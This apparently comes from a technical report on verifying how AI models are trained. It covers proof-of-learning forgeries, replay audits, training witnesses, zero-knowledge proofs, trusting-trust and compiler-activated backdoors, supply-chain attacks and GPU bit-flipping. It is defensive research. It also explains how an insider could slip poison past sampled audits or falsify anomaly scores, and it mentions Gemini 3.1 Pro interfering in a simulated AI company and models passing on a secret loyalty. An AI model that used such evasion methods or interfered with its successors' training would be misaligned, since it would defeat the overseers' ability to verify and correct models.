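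A better version of the forgery avoids the large jump by inventing checkpoints. The forger draws random numbers from the correct distribution and arranges them in the same order of size as the stolen weights, so that the largest number goes where the largest weight is, and so on. The result passes the test for randomness, which measures only the overall spread of the numbers, but it is fairly close to the stolen model. The forger then fills the gap between the two with invented checkpoints, each less than δ from the one before. If the gap is 100 units wide and δ is 1, just over 100 checkpoints are enough.

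The forger still needs data that seems to lead from each checkpoint to the next, so they alter the samples to make the gradient almost zero. When the verifier replays a stretch of training, the weights hardly move and stay within δ of the next invented checkpoint. In most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the forged logs took less work than honest training and matched the verifier's replay more closely than genuine logs did.

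Fang and the seven researchers who first proposed proof-of-learning then published *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). They reported forgeries that took even less computation and worked under a wider range of verification settings, and concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Xia and colleagues trace the weakness to the tolerance, because a forger can make a large change through many small ones that each pass.

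The original claim would have been of limited use against poisoning even if it had held. It concerned how much computing time a forgery takes, and an insider at an AI laboratory isn't trying to save computing time. They can train the poisoned model in full on the company's machines, then look for a log in which clean batches appear to lead to the same weights. An exact comparison makes this much harder, because the clean batches would have to reproduce every bit of each checkpoint the verifier examines.

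### Testing what a model has just memorised

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud try to verify which data a model was trained on, rather than how much work went into training it. They call any method that does this a proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over the dataset, the order of the samples, the training settings and a series of checkpoints.

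Their method fixes the random seed before training, in a way the verifier can check afterwards. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. A developer who could choose it freely might try many seeds until one gave a useful result, or work out a convenient starting point after training, as the forgers did.

The other part relies on a habit of language models. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training moves on to other texts. For a sample z, the verifier can measure the advantage at any checkpoint:

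memorisation of z = average error on unseen text − error on z

If the log records that the developer trained on some data z between steps 4,000 and 5,000, the model's error on unseen text minus its error on z should rise between those two checkpoints. The subtraction removes the effect of the model's general improvement over the same period. The verifier only has to run the checkpoints on some text, without training anything, and small rounding differences don't matter.

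Choi and colleagues reported that their tests caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. Invented checkpoints fail because they show no sign of having recently memorised the right samples. The tests can also detect when a developer falsely claims to have trained on particular data.

This kind of test is weakest against small undeclared additions, the attack that matters most here, because the verifier tests only the samples on the declared list. If an insider adds 250 poisoned documents to a run with millions of declared ones, the model still memorises the declared ones at the expected points in training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared this kind of test with their own system and found that the test could not reliably detect added data.

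### Commit, seal, sample, replay

Xia and colleagues built ReplayAudit, which also replays training steps but requires an exact match. They designed it for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model but doesn't trust that company to do the work as agreed. The system has four stages.

1. **Commit.** Both sides fix the base model, the settings and the dataset's Merkle root before training. During training, the company hashes a record of each step, which covers the batch, the full training state before and after, the model's error and the size of the weight change. Each record includes the hash of the previous one. The company also saves a checkpoint every few steps.
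2. **Seal.** When training ends, the company sends the auditor a final hash that fixes all the records.
3. **Sample.** Only then does a random number decide which steps the auditor will check.
4. **Replay.** The auditor loads the last checkpoint before each chosen step, trains forward to that step and compares the results with the records, bit for bit.

The company must seal its records before the sample is chosen, because if it knew the sample in advance, it could do those steps honestly and cheat on the others. In the full design, the random number that determines the sample comes from a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule. The prototype generated its own random number after the seal. The company must also be allowed to seal only once. Otherwise, it could prepare several sets of records and submit one whose sample missed the steps where it cheated.

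The researchers tested the prototype on a 100-step run with a 7-billion-weight model. They falsified the reported error at step 19 and the reported size of the change at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The random sample of ten steps included 35 and 51 but not 19. The auditor accepted seven steps, then stopped at step 35, where the recorded size of the change was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the tampering there.

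### The odds of catching an altered step

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are invalid, and the auditor picks s steps at random. The chance that the first pick is valid is (N − k)/N. If it is, one fewer valid step remains among one fewer steps, so the chance for the second is (N − k − 1)/(N − 1). The auditor misses everything only if all s picks are valid:

chance of detection = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

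If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps at random and five of the 200 are invalid, the chance of picking at least one invalid step is 1 − (195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191), or 22.8%. In a very long run, each pick barely changes the odds for the next, so if the auditor checks 1% of the steps, the chance of picking at least one of k invalid steps is almost exactly 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Steps in the run | Steps checked | Invalid steps | Chance of detection |
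|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 22.8% |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 40.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works well against prolonged tampering but badly against a single intervention. Suppose each batch in the million-step run holds 1,000 samples. If an insider slips one poisoned sample into each of 250 steps, the audit has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the insider puts all 250 into one step, the chance is 1%. Souly and colleagues scattered their poison throughout training, so the effect of a single dose might not last as well. But if the insider spread the poison over five steps near the end of the run, with 50 samples in each, the chance of detection would still be under 5%.

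Only the altered step fails when the auditor replays it. Later steps pass because each follows correctly from the altered weights.

Replaying from a checkpoint also checks the steps on the way to the chosen one, which gives the auditor some extra coverage. For one pattern of five skipped updates in 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculated that this raised the chance of covering at least one from 22.8% to 55%. Checking more steps also helps, but it takes a lot of computation when few steps are invalid. If only one step in 200 was altered, an auditor has to pick 180 to have a 90% chance of including it, and at that point it makes more sense to repeat the whole run.

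### Checking the suspicious steps more often

A batch full of unfamiliar text might produce an unusual error or an unusually large weight change, so ReplayAudit scores each training step by how far the change in error and the size of the update depart from their typical values. It takes about 80% of its sample from the 15% of steps with the highest scores and picks the rest at random from the steps not already chosen.

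Its success depends heavily on the kind of cheating. In three 200-step runs with a 7-billion-weight model, the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five steps in each, and the high-scoring group contained nine of the 15 altered steps. In three other runs they skipped five updates in each, and the group contained one of the 15 skipped updates, fewer than chance would give.

They then timed audits of a 100-step run with a 1.5-billion-weight model. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many steps an auditor would have to choose for at least a 90% chance of including an altered one, and used that number in the audit.

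| Type of cheating | Steps chosen, random / scored | Median time, random / scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s | 49% less |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s | 67% less |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s | 38% more |

A real auditor could not count on these savings, because the researchers set the sample sizes using knowledge an auditor would lack, namely which steps had been altered. All the timings come from audits of a single honest run. The tests of poisoned batches used simulated records in which the poison stood out, so they don't show whether real poison would stand out too.

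The company being audited also writes the figures that determine the scores. When the researchers replaced the figures for the altered steps with unremarkable ones, none of those steps reached the high-scoring group, and the auditor needed 92 checks, compared with 74 under purely random sampling. Replaying a step would expose its false figure, but the false figure makes a replay less likely. An auditor who expects a capable insider should therefore choose most steps at random.

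Hashing and saving the records added less than 1% to the time per training step. Making the training exactly repeatable added between 13% and 50% for the 7-billion-weight model, with the largest increase for long texts.

### A witness on the trainer's own machine

ReplayAudit's auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the checkpoints and batches. Liu and Sharma designed a system for verifiers who have neither. A small program runs beside the training job, records every step, immediately replays about 1% of them and signs the results. The verifier reads only the signed record, which Liu and Sharma call a witness.

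Saving the full weights at every step would be far too slow, so the program records a sketch of them instead. It multiplies each weight matrix, W, by a fixed random matrix, Q, that has only a few columns:

sketch = W × Q

If W is a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix and Q has 20 columns, the sketch contains 40,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The program then hashes the sketch. A change to the weights, Δ, leaves the sketch unchanged only if Δ × Q = 0. Because Q is random, this requires the attacker to alter at least 21 weights in each affected row, which makes the change easier to find by spot checks.

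The program uses a hash of the record to choose which steps to replay, after the trainer has committed to their results. It compares the sketches, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. It also measures the size of the training code, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data in it.

When training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Its overhead is far lower than OPEN-1B's, presumably in part because a witness replays each step on the machine that ran it.

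Liu and Sharma report that added, removed or replaced data is almost certain to be detected if there is enough of it to poison a model. But in those tests they spread the altered data evenly over the run. Replaying 1% of steps would still miss poisoned data confined to one step 99 times in 100. They also tried to change a trained model's behaviour without changing its sketch, and the sketch revealed every attempt. That model was small, with 100 million weights, and a determined attacker might try harder.

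The signed record is trustworthy only if the program that signs it is. The trainer has full user-level control of the machine that runs the program, so Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling it to make it hard to understand or change. They assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. They describe the part of the protection that stops other code from interfering with the running program as best-effort. An insider with no experience of taking software apart might give up, but an intelligence service employs specialists in this work and would need to succeed only once to sign false records for any run.

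Liu and Sharma note that a cryptographic proof could replace the obfuscation, though it would be slower. The program could also run in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip. Liu and Sharma also take the starting weights as given because the verifier can inspect them. That is reasonable when the weights are random numbers, but not when a developer fine-tunes a base model, because nobody can see a backdoor by inspecting the base model's weights.

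### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement would be that the developer has a dataset with a certain Merkle root, and that running an agreed program on it from agreed starting weights produces weights with a certain hash. The verifier would learn neither the data nor the weights. A full proof covers every step, so it rules out even a single altered step, which an audit by sampling could miss.

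To make such a proof, the developer rewrites the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers, commits to all the intermediate values and answers random challenges. A false set of values would almost certainly fail them. A simpler technique from 1979, Freivalds' check, shows how a random challenge can replace a long calculation. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying A by B takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and test whether

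A × (B × r) = C × r

This test takes about 50 million multiplications. If C is wrong, the test misses the error at most half the time, so eight tests all miss it at most once in 256. When Xia and colleagues tried this on matrices of that size, it took 50 milliseconds, compared with 48 seconds for repeating the multiplication in whole numbers. It was only 3.7 times as fast as a quicker exact method using floating-point arithmetic.

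With that test, checking takes little computation, but nothing is hidden. A zero-knowledge proof requires the developer to do much more computation, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the step. Whole-number arithmetic also suits neural networks badly, because training produces both very large and very small values. When Xia and colleagues tried to run a language model with it, some values overflowed the available range.

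Proving has therefore been very slow. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* that their method, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. Liu and Sharma report that zkDL, a 2025 system, needs less than a second per step for a network of the same size, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical. If zkDL's time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights could need more than a day for each step.

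Fine-tuning is more promising because it takes fewer steps and often trains only a small set of added weights. VeriLoRA, published in 2026, reports proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for this kind of fine-tuning. Proving a run of 2,000 steps would then take roughly three to six days, which a company might accept for an important release. An ordinary training step on Xia and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model took about 3.5 seconds, so proving would be dozens of times slower than training if the setups were comparable.

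Other researchers are trying to prove more or to use different methods. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to rules about where the data came from, and zkLLMPoT (2026) proves properties of the final checkpoint. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in their paper's title that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible". Liu and Sharma describe that work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware, so it is a design that laboratories cannot yet use.

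### Poison in the declared data

None of these methods detects harmful data that the developer has declared. Xia and colleagues included this case as a control in a large simulation of attacks, and the audit caught it 0% of the time. It could not have done otherwise, because the simulation counts training on declared data as valid whatever the data contains. A real audit would also accept such a run, and so would an exact repeat of the training. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm with near certainty that the model trained on the poisoned samples as declared.

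These proofs don't hinder an outsider who plants poison on the web, since the poison enters through the declared data anyway. But an insider can no longer secretly add samples during the run without some risk of detection. To avoid that risk, they have to put the poison into the declared dataset, where it must get past the filters and the second reviewer, and where it stays afterwards.

That record can help investigators when something goes wrong. Suppose users discover, nine months after release, that a coding model leaves out the password check whenever a file contains a certain variable name. Investigators can search the declared data for the name. If they find 250 documents that contain it, the signed records show who supplied them and which other models trained on them. If they find none, and the developer has proved that the declared data produced the model, that is evidence that the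 cause lies elsewhere, such as in the training code or the base model. Without that proof, an empty search is weak evidence, because the model might have trained on poisoned documents that the developer never declared.

Others can search the record only if they have some access to it. A witness stores a short hash of every run of words above a set length, so a verifier can check whether a known passage went into training without receiving the rest of the data. This finds only exact copies, so an attacker can defeat it by changing a few words in each document. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data completely, so the developer would also have to prove, for example, that no sample matches a list of known poison, or let an auditor search the data privately.

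A state-level attacker would try to write poison that looks harmless even to someone searching for it. A correct temperature conversion from the Phantom Transfer dataset, for example, would not stand out in any search. But investigators who know that the declared data is complete can still test a suspicion by leaving out one supplier's data, fine-tuning the model again and checking whether the strange preference disappears. They can do this only if the developer has kept the data itself for as long as the model is in use, because they can't search a Merkle root or retrain a model on it.

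## What if the software that trains the model has been altered?

A complete record of the training data is useful only if the training software did what its source code describes. If someone has altered a library or a compiler (the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip), a second team that repeats the run with the same tools will reproduce the same bad weights, and the hashes will match.

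### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in his prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can remain altered even when all the source code is clean. He began with a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra code.

Next, he pointed out that programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use each version to compile the next. Suppose they want it to translate the code `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. They first have to write the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once they have compiled and installed that version, they can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler can already translate it. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiled version still contains it.

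Thompson combined these ideas to hide a way into Unix:

1. He added code to the compiler that detected when it was compiling the Unix login program, and made that program accept a password of his as well as the user's own.
2. He added more code that detected when the compiler was compiling its own source, and inserted both additions into the result.
3. He compiled this altered source and installed the result as the official compiler.
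4. He deleted both additions from the source.

Anyone who then reads the source of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help either, because the installed version puts both additions back. Security researchers call this a trusting-trust attack. Thompson noted that he could have altered any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, and that such flaws are harder to detect at lower levels. Real cases seem to be rare, though the blogger jpluimers counts a 2009 virus in the Delphi programming tools as one in *Ken Thompson* (2016).

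### The software around a training run

| Software | Its job | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Computes gradients and updates the weights | Add a hidden push to each update |
| Model compiler | Turns the model's operations into fast code for a chip | Give a different answer when a trigger is present |
| Data loader | Selects and shuffles the samples | Change their order or substitute others |
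| Tokeniser | Splits text into tokens | Turn an ordinary phrase into a trigger |
| Checkpoint reader | Opens files of saved weights | Run a program hidden in the file |
| Container image | Packages the system and libraries that every machine runs | Spread any of these changes to the whole cluster |

Attackers can plant a backdoor in an image model just by changing the order of its training samples. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which backdoors planted this way worked 45% of the time on average, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Every sample in such a run is genuine, so neither Merkle proofs nor Sentry's running totals would reveal the change. To catch it, an auditor needs a data order that the developer fixed in advance and a separate loader to check it with.

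Training still uses the kind of software Thompson originally targeted, a compiler. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) explains that PyTorch's model compiler records the model's operations, converts them into simpler code, and passes that code to GCC or Clang for ordinary processors, or to Triton for GPUs. GCC and Clang can compile themselves, so they could carry a trusting-trust attack from version to version. PyTorch and Triton don't compile themselves, so if someone tampers with either, a laboratory can remove the change by rebuilding from clean source with an honest compiler.

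Most attacks on software libraries are of this simpler kind and end when the victim installs a clean copy, but any model the victim trained in the meantime keeps its altered weights.

### Backdoors added by a model compiler

Clifford and colleagues' attack starts with a trained model that has not been tampered with. They altered TVM, a widely used model compiler, so that it added a small trigger detector to the compiled program. When the detector finds the trigger, the program replaces the model's output with one chosen by the attacker. In their tests, the attack worked every time and never changed the output for inputs without the trigger.

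One of their triggers is the spacing between uses of the word "and". A classifier for harmful text approved a message about blowing up buses when the message had the right spacing. The researchers estimate that there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible spacings of that kind, and the one they chose doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. Their image trigger is far harder to guess because there are 2³⁰⁰ possibilities.

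The backdoor was never in the training data, so inspecting the data won't reveal it. The weights are also unchanged, so their hash matches the approved one. The only trace is in the compiled program. In BERT, a small language model, the backdoor was about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues think finding such code is generally infeasible unless the defender already knows how the attack works.

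The same trick could poison a later model. If a laboratory compiles its data filter with the altered compiler, an outsider who knows the spacing can publish harmful documents that the filter will approve. Testers could plant thousands of known bad samples and still see a normal catch rate.

Later researchers altered the model's weights instead of the compiler. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to save time, which changes the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that the outputs of compiled image classifiers differed from the originals by around a millionth or less. They then prepared models in which, when the input contains a trigger, one internal value falls just below a threshold before compilation and just above it afterwards. Later layers turn that shift into a different answer.

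Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of chip. Before compilation, the backdoor trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96.6% of the time. In one test, they made a backdoor that appeared with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU but not in five other setups.

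The researchers also found that compilation could change the answers of 31 of 100 popular public models that nobody had tampered with. This is less worrying than it sounds, because they searched for inputs on which each model's top two answers were almost tied.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, did something similar with seven language models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Their backdoor needs both a trigger word and one of the optimisations that companies use to run models faster. On average, it worked 85% of the time with PyTorch's compiler, 62% with CUDA Graphs, which mainly changes how the GPU launches its work, and 95% with weights compressed to 8 bits. The attack built for PyTorch's compiler still worked 55% of the time on vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

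Each of the four main tasks had only two possible answers, such as whether a review was positive or negative, so the study shows that an attacker can flip a decision. That is much easier than making a model write subtly flawed code. The backdoor also wasn't perfectly hidden, because even without the optimisation, about a tenth of the triggered inputs failed to get the normal answer. Fine-tuning the later layers on a small set of trusted data cut the attack's success rate to 2% or less.

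These results give laboratories good reason to run their safety tests on the compiled, compressed version that users will get. A laboratory can also compile the approved weights again on a separate, clean system and compare the two programs. That would expose ImpNet, but not the attacks by Chen's and Wang's groups, because an unaltered compiler turns the weights prepared for those attacks into the same backdoored program every time. Repeating the training exactly would expose those weights if someone had secretly edited them.

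### What attackers have done so far

Publicly reported attacks on AI packages have been cruder. On 31 December 2022, PyTorch warned that anyone who had used pip to install its experimental nightly version on Linux since 25 December had also installed malicious software. PyTorch kept a package called torchtriton on its own server. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that copy instead. When someone loaded it, it sent out login keys, system details and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

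In December 2024, an attacker added malicious code to four releases of Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines. The first release appeared on 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The second stayed up for about an hour, and the attacker published two more on 7 December.

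For the first two releases, the attacker tampered with a cache, a store of files that the project's automated build system reused. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that those releases came with attestations, which correctly recorded that the official build system had published them. For the last two, the attacker used an old access token that nobody had revoked, and those releases had no attestations. The records helped investigators work out what had happened, but a user who checked only that an attestation existed would have accepted the first two malicious releases.

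The main case of 2026 involved LiteLLM, which lets programs send requests to many companies' models. On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the developers believe the attack came through Trivy, a tool they used to scan for security problems. The malicious code stole credentials, and Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) explains that in the second version it ran without anyone loading the package. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the code spread to clusters of machines. It did this by copying itself over a network, not by hiding in a compiler.

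These attackers wanted credentials and computing power, and the accounts describe no altered models. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker with a researcher's stolen credentials may be able to write to a dataset, and one who wanted to alter a model would have good reason to avoid anything as noticeable as mining cryptocurrency.

### Controlling which software gets in

Developers can pin each library, accepting only one exact version with a known hash. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies. A laboratory can also keep its own mirror, a private copy of every approved package, and block its training machines from downloading anything else. Either measure would have kept out the fake torchtriton package if the laboratory had already approved the genuine one.

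Waiting a week before approving new versions would have avoided all three attacks, since the longest lasted about five days. A week would not have been long enough for xz, where the first tampered release was public for almost five weeks. Waiting only works if other people install the new version and notice the problem, and it delays urgent security fixes. Changes to the mirror need a second person's approval, as changes to datasets do.

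Reproducible builds help detect tampering with the build system. If a second party had built Ultralytics from its public source on a clean machine, the result would have differed from the malicious release. But if both parties use a compiler with Thompson's additions, they will get identical, corrupted programs.

A drastic remedy is to rebuild the compiler from almost nothing. Fisher (2018), in *Bootstrapping a C compiler*, imagines starting with a handwritten program that only converts typed codes into machine code and is small enough for a person to check completely. Programmers would use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat the process with each new tool until they had a full compiler made without the old one. This takes a lot of work, and they would still have to trust the computer they used.

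### Compiling the compiler twice

A less laborious test uses a second compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out the method in detail. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source code, and T is an unrelated compiler that can also compile s. Writing T(s) for the program that T produces from s, the tester makes two new compilers:

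A₁ = T(s)

A₂ = A₁(s)

The tester then checks whether A₂ is identical to A, bit for bit.

A₁ will not match A, because T translates s in its own way. But if T translates it correctly, A₁ behaves as s describes. An unaltered A also behaves as s describes, so A₁ and A should produce identical output from the same input. When that input is s, A₁ produces A₂ and A produces a new copy of A, so A₂ should match the new copy.

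If A contains Thompson's additions, it inserts them whenever it compiles s, so every new copy of A contains them too. A₂ does not match A, because neither s nor T contained the additions and so A₂ lacks them.

A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it's harmless. For the test to work, s has to be the source from which the developers built A. A also has to produce the same output every time it compiles s, since a difference may just be a date that the compiler writes into its output. T can be slow and have bugs, as long as it compiles s correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden additions.

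The test machine and the program that compares the files must also be free of tampering. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) mentions an attack that the victim missed even after examining the compiled programs, because the altered compiler had also corrupted the tool used to examine them. A state-level attacker might try to corrupt the tester's compiler as well, but would have to guess which one the tester would choose. The tester can make this harder by repeating the test with several unrelated compilers.

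### Training on two software stacks

A laboratory can use Wheeler's test on the compiler that builds its training software, then build that software from source code that people have reviewed. To check the training in a similar way, it would train the model with two independent sets of software, such as PyTorch on NVIDIA chips and Google's JAX on Google's own chips, and compare the results.

Rounding differences would give the two models different weights even without tampering. Wheeler's method avoids a similar problem by compiling twice. T influences the contents of A₁ but not those of A₂, which depend only on what A₁ does. Training has no second stage that would remove the rounding differences from the weights.

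Exact arithmetic, as in OPEN-1B, solves part of the problem. Auditors can repeat its training steps on different chips, which need different low-level compilers, so tampering with one compiler would probably cause a mismatch. But all the auditors use Gensyn's training program, and a malicious change to that program could affect every copy in the same way. A closer equivalent would be a second program, written by another team from an exact description of every operation and its order. The company would then pay for that work as well as for slower training.

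Comparing single training steps takes less compute. Both sets of software start each step from the same checkpoint and batch, so rounding errors have no time to build up. An attacker could still hide a small change to the weights among the rounding differences, but averaging over many steps could reveal it if the change is always in the same direction. Suppose the rounding difference in that direction is random and typically 1 unit per step, while the attacker's change is 0.1 units. Over 10,000 steps, the average rounding difference shrinks to about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 units, while the attacker's average change stays at 0.1. However, real rounding differences may not be so random, and software that tampers with only a few chosen batches would probably escape detection.

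### When a model helps to train its successor

AI companies now use models to write training code, filter data and generate samples for newer models. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on through any of these jobs, much as Thompson's compiler corrupted its successors. The model might add a malicious line of code, approve poisoned documents, or write harmless-looking samples that transmit a preference, as in subliminal learning.

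The comparison holds best when the company also uses the model to check its own work, because engineers who ask a subverted model to review the training code are relying on a corrupted examination tool, just as the victim was.

But Thompson's compiler copies its additions exactly, whereas training passes on a model's traits unreliably. If a trait had an 80% chance of reaching each successor, it would have a 33% chance of surviving five generations. Developers also change the model's design and most of its data between generations, which makes it harder for subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer to carry a trait over. Thompson could delete his additions from the source, but a laboratory can keep a record of the code and data used to train each model.

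Most traits also lack anything like Thompson's second addition, which made the compiler corrupt its successors. A model that prefers Ronald Reagan has no particular reason to spread that preference, but a model with a broad secret loyalty might have a reason to spread its loyalty. It could also adapt its methods to a new training process, whereas Thompson's additions would stop working if programmers changed the compiler's source so much that the hidden code no longer recognised it.

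Gemini 3.1 Pro's interference in the simulated AI company and Phantom Transfer provide experimental evidence for separate parts of this loop. The first involved single acts of interference and the second a single transfer, so they don't show that a trait could keep reproducing itself over many generations.

Developers could adapt Wheeler's idea by training two small successors, one on data that their own model had filtered or written and the other on data from an unrelated model made by a different company. The successors' weights would differ even without tampering, so the developers would have to compare their behaviour instead. Like other comparisons of small models, this would probably reveal only a broad bias that one successor had inherited.

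Starting each new model from random weights prevents it from inheriting a backdoor directly from the old model's weights. The old model can then influence the new one only through the code and data, where people have a chance to find what it added. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computing, but it starts from the old weights and any backdoor in them.

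## Can the chips and their firmware be trusted?

A laboratory can rebuild every compiler and library from reviewed source and still run them on servers whose firmware it has never read. Firmware is the built-in code that controls a device, and it starts before the operating system does. A modern GPU contains several small processors that run their own firmware to start the chip, manage its resources and handle its cryptographic keys. Network cards, which carry gradients between machines in a large training run, also run firmware.

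Many servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Administrators use it to restart a server or replace its firmware remotely, even when the server is off. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) explains that a BMC works outside the operating system's control and has full access to the machine. An attacker who takes over a BMC may therefore be able to rewrite the firmware that runs beneath all the software the laboratory has checked.

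### How a machine proves what it is running

Secure boot is meant to stop a machine from starting altered firmware. A chip first runs a program that its maker fixed in the silicon. That program checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the one after it. Engineers call the fixed program and the secret keys in the chip a hardware root of trust, because every later check depends on them.

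Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software a machine has started. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes, and the maker's certificates show that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied this process on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip, and only one of the chip's security processors can use it. A laboratory can compare the signed hashes with its approved list and withhold its data and weights from any machine whose hashes don't match.

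The signature also has to show how old the firmware is, because old versions often have known flaws. AMD's server processors do this by repeatedly hashing a secret root seed. In simplified form:

seed for version 255 = root seed

seed for version i − 1 = H(seed for version i)

Each firmware version receives only its own seed, from which it derives its signing key. An attacker who breaks into version 10 can hash its seed to get the seeds for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 11, and would need the root seed to sign as any version.

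A valid attestation covers the software that the machine loaded at launch, so it doesn't show which data the machine read afterwards. Gu and colleagues also found that most of NVIDIA's code for this system is closed and hard to inspect, so the attestation mainly shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA signed.

### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing protects a running program from the people who operate the machine. The program runs in a secure enclave, which on a server is usually a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The host's administrators don't have the keys, so they can't simply open the memory during training and edit a weight.

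The system encrypts and authenticates everything that passes between the main processor and an H100 GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, and that its successor, the B100, does both. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the chip package to reach the memory, which would probably destroy the chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), GPUs in the B100's generation, Blackwell, release a session's keys only after attestation succeeds.

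Network cards and disks are outside the protected area, so the software has to encrypt data before sending it to them. The engineer who launches the training run usually has a valid login inside the protected area and can still change the run. The laboratory also has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, the secrecy of their keys, and everyone with physical access to the server.

### Ruining a model by flipping bits

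An attacker who only wants to crash a run or damage a model has the easiest task, and researchers have publicly demonstrated such an attack using Rowhammer, in which very rapid access to some rows of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight such flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction turned off. The attacker was an ordinary user who shared the GPU with the victim.

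The team tried four of these flips on five image classifiers that stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. Two of them changed the top bit of a weight's exponent, which multiplies a typical small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Either of these flips alone could wreck any of the five models, and one model's accuracy fell from about 80% to under 0.1%. The other two flips changed less important bits and made almost no difference.

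Turning on error correction stopped this attack and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, but it didn't stop a later attack, described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The A6000's error correction is thought to work on blocks of 16 bytes, and can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. The GPUThor attack caused so many flips that some blocks had two or three. With error correction on, it crashed the A6000 about once an hour and, after about four days of preparation, gave an ordinary user's program full control of the host machine. Other attacks from 2026 had already achieved such control on cards without error correction (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). NVIDIA issued a security notice about GPUThor on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

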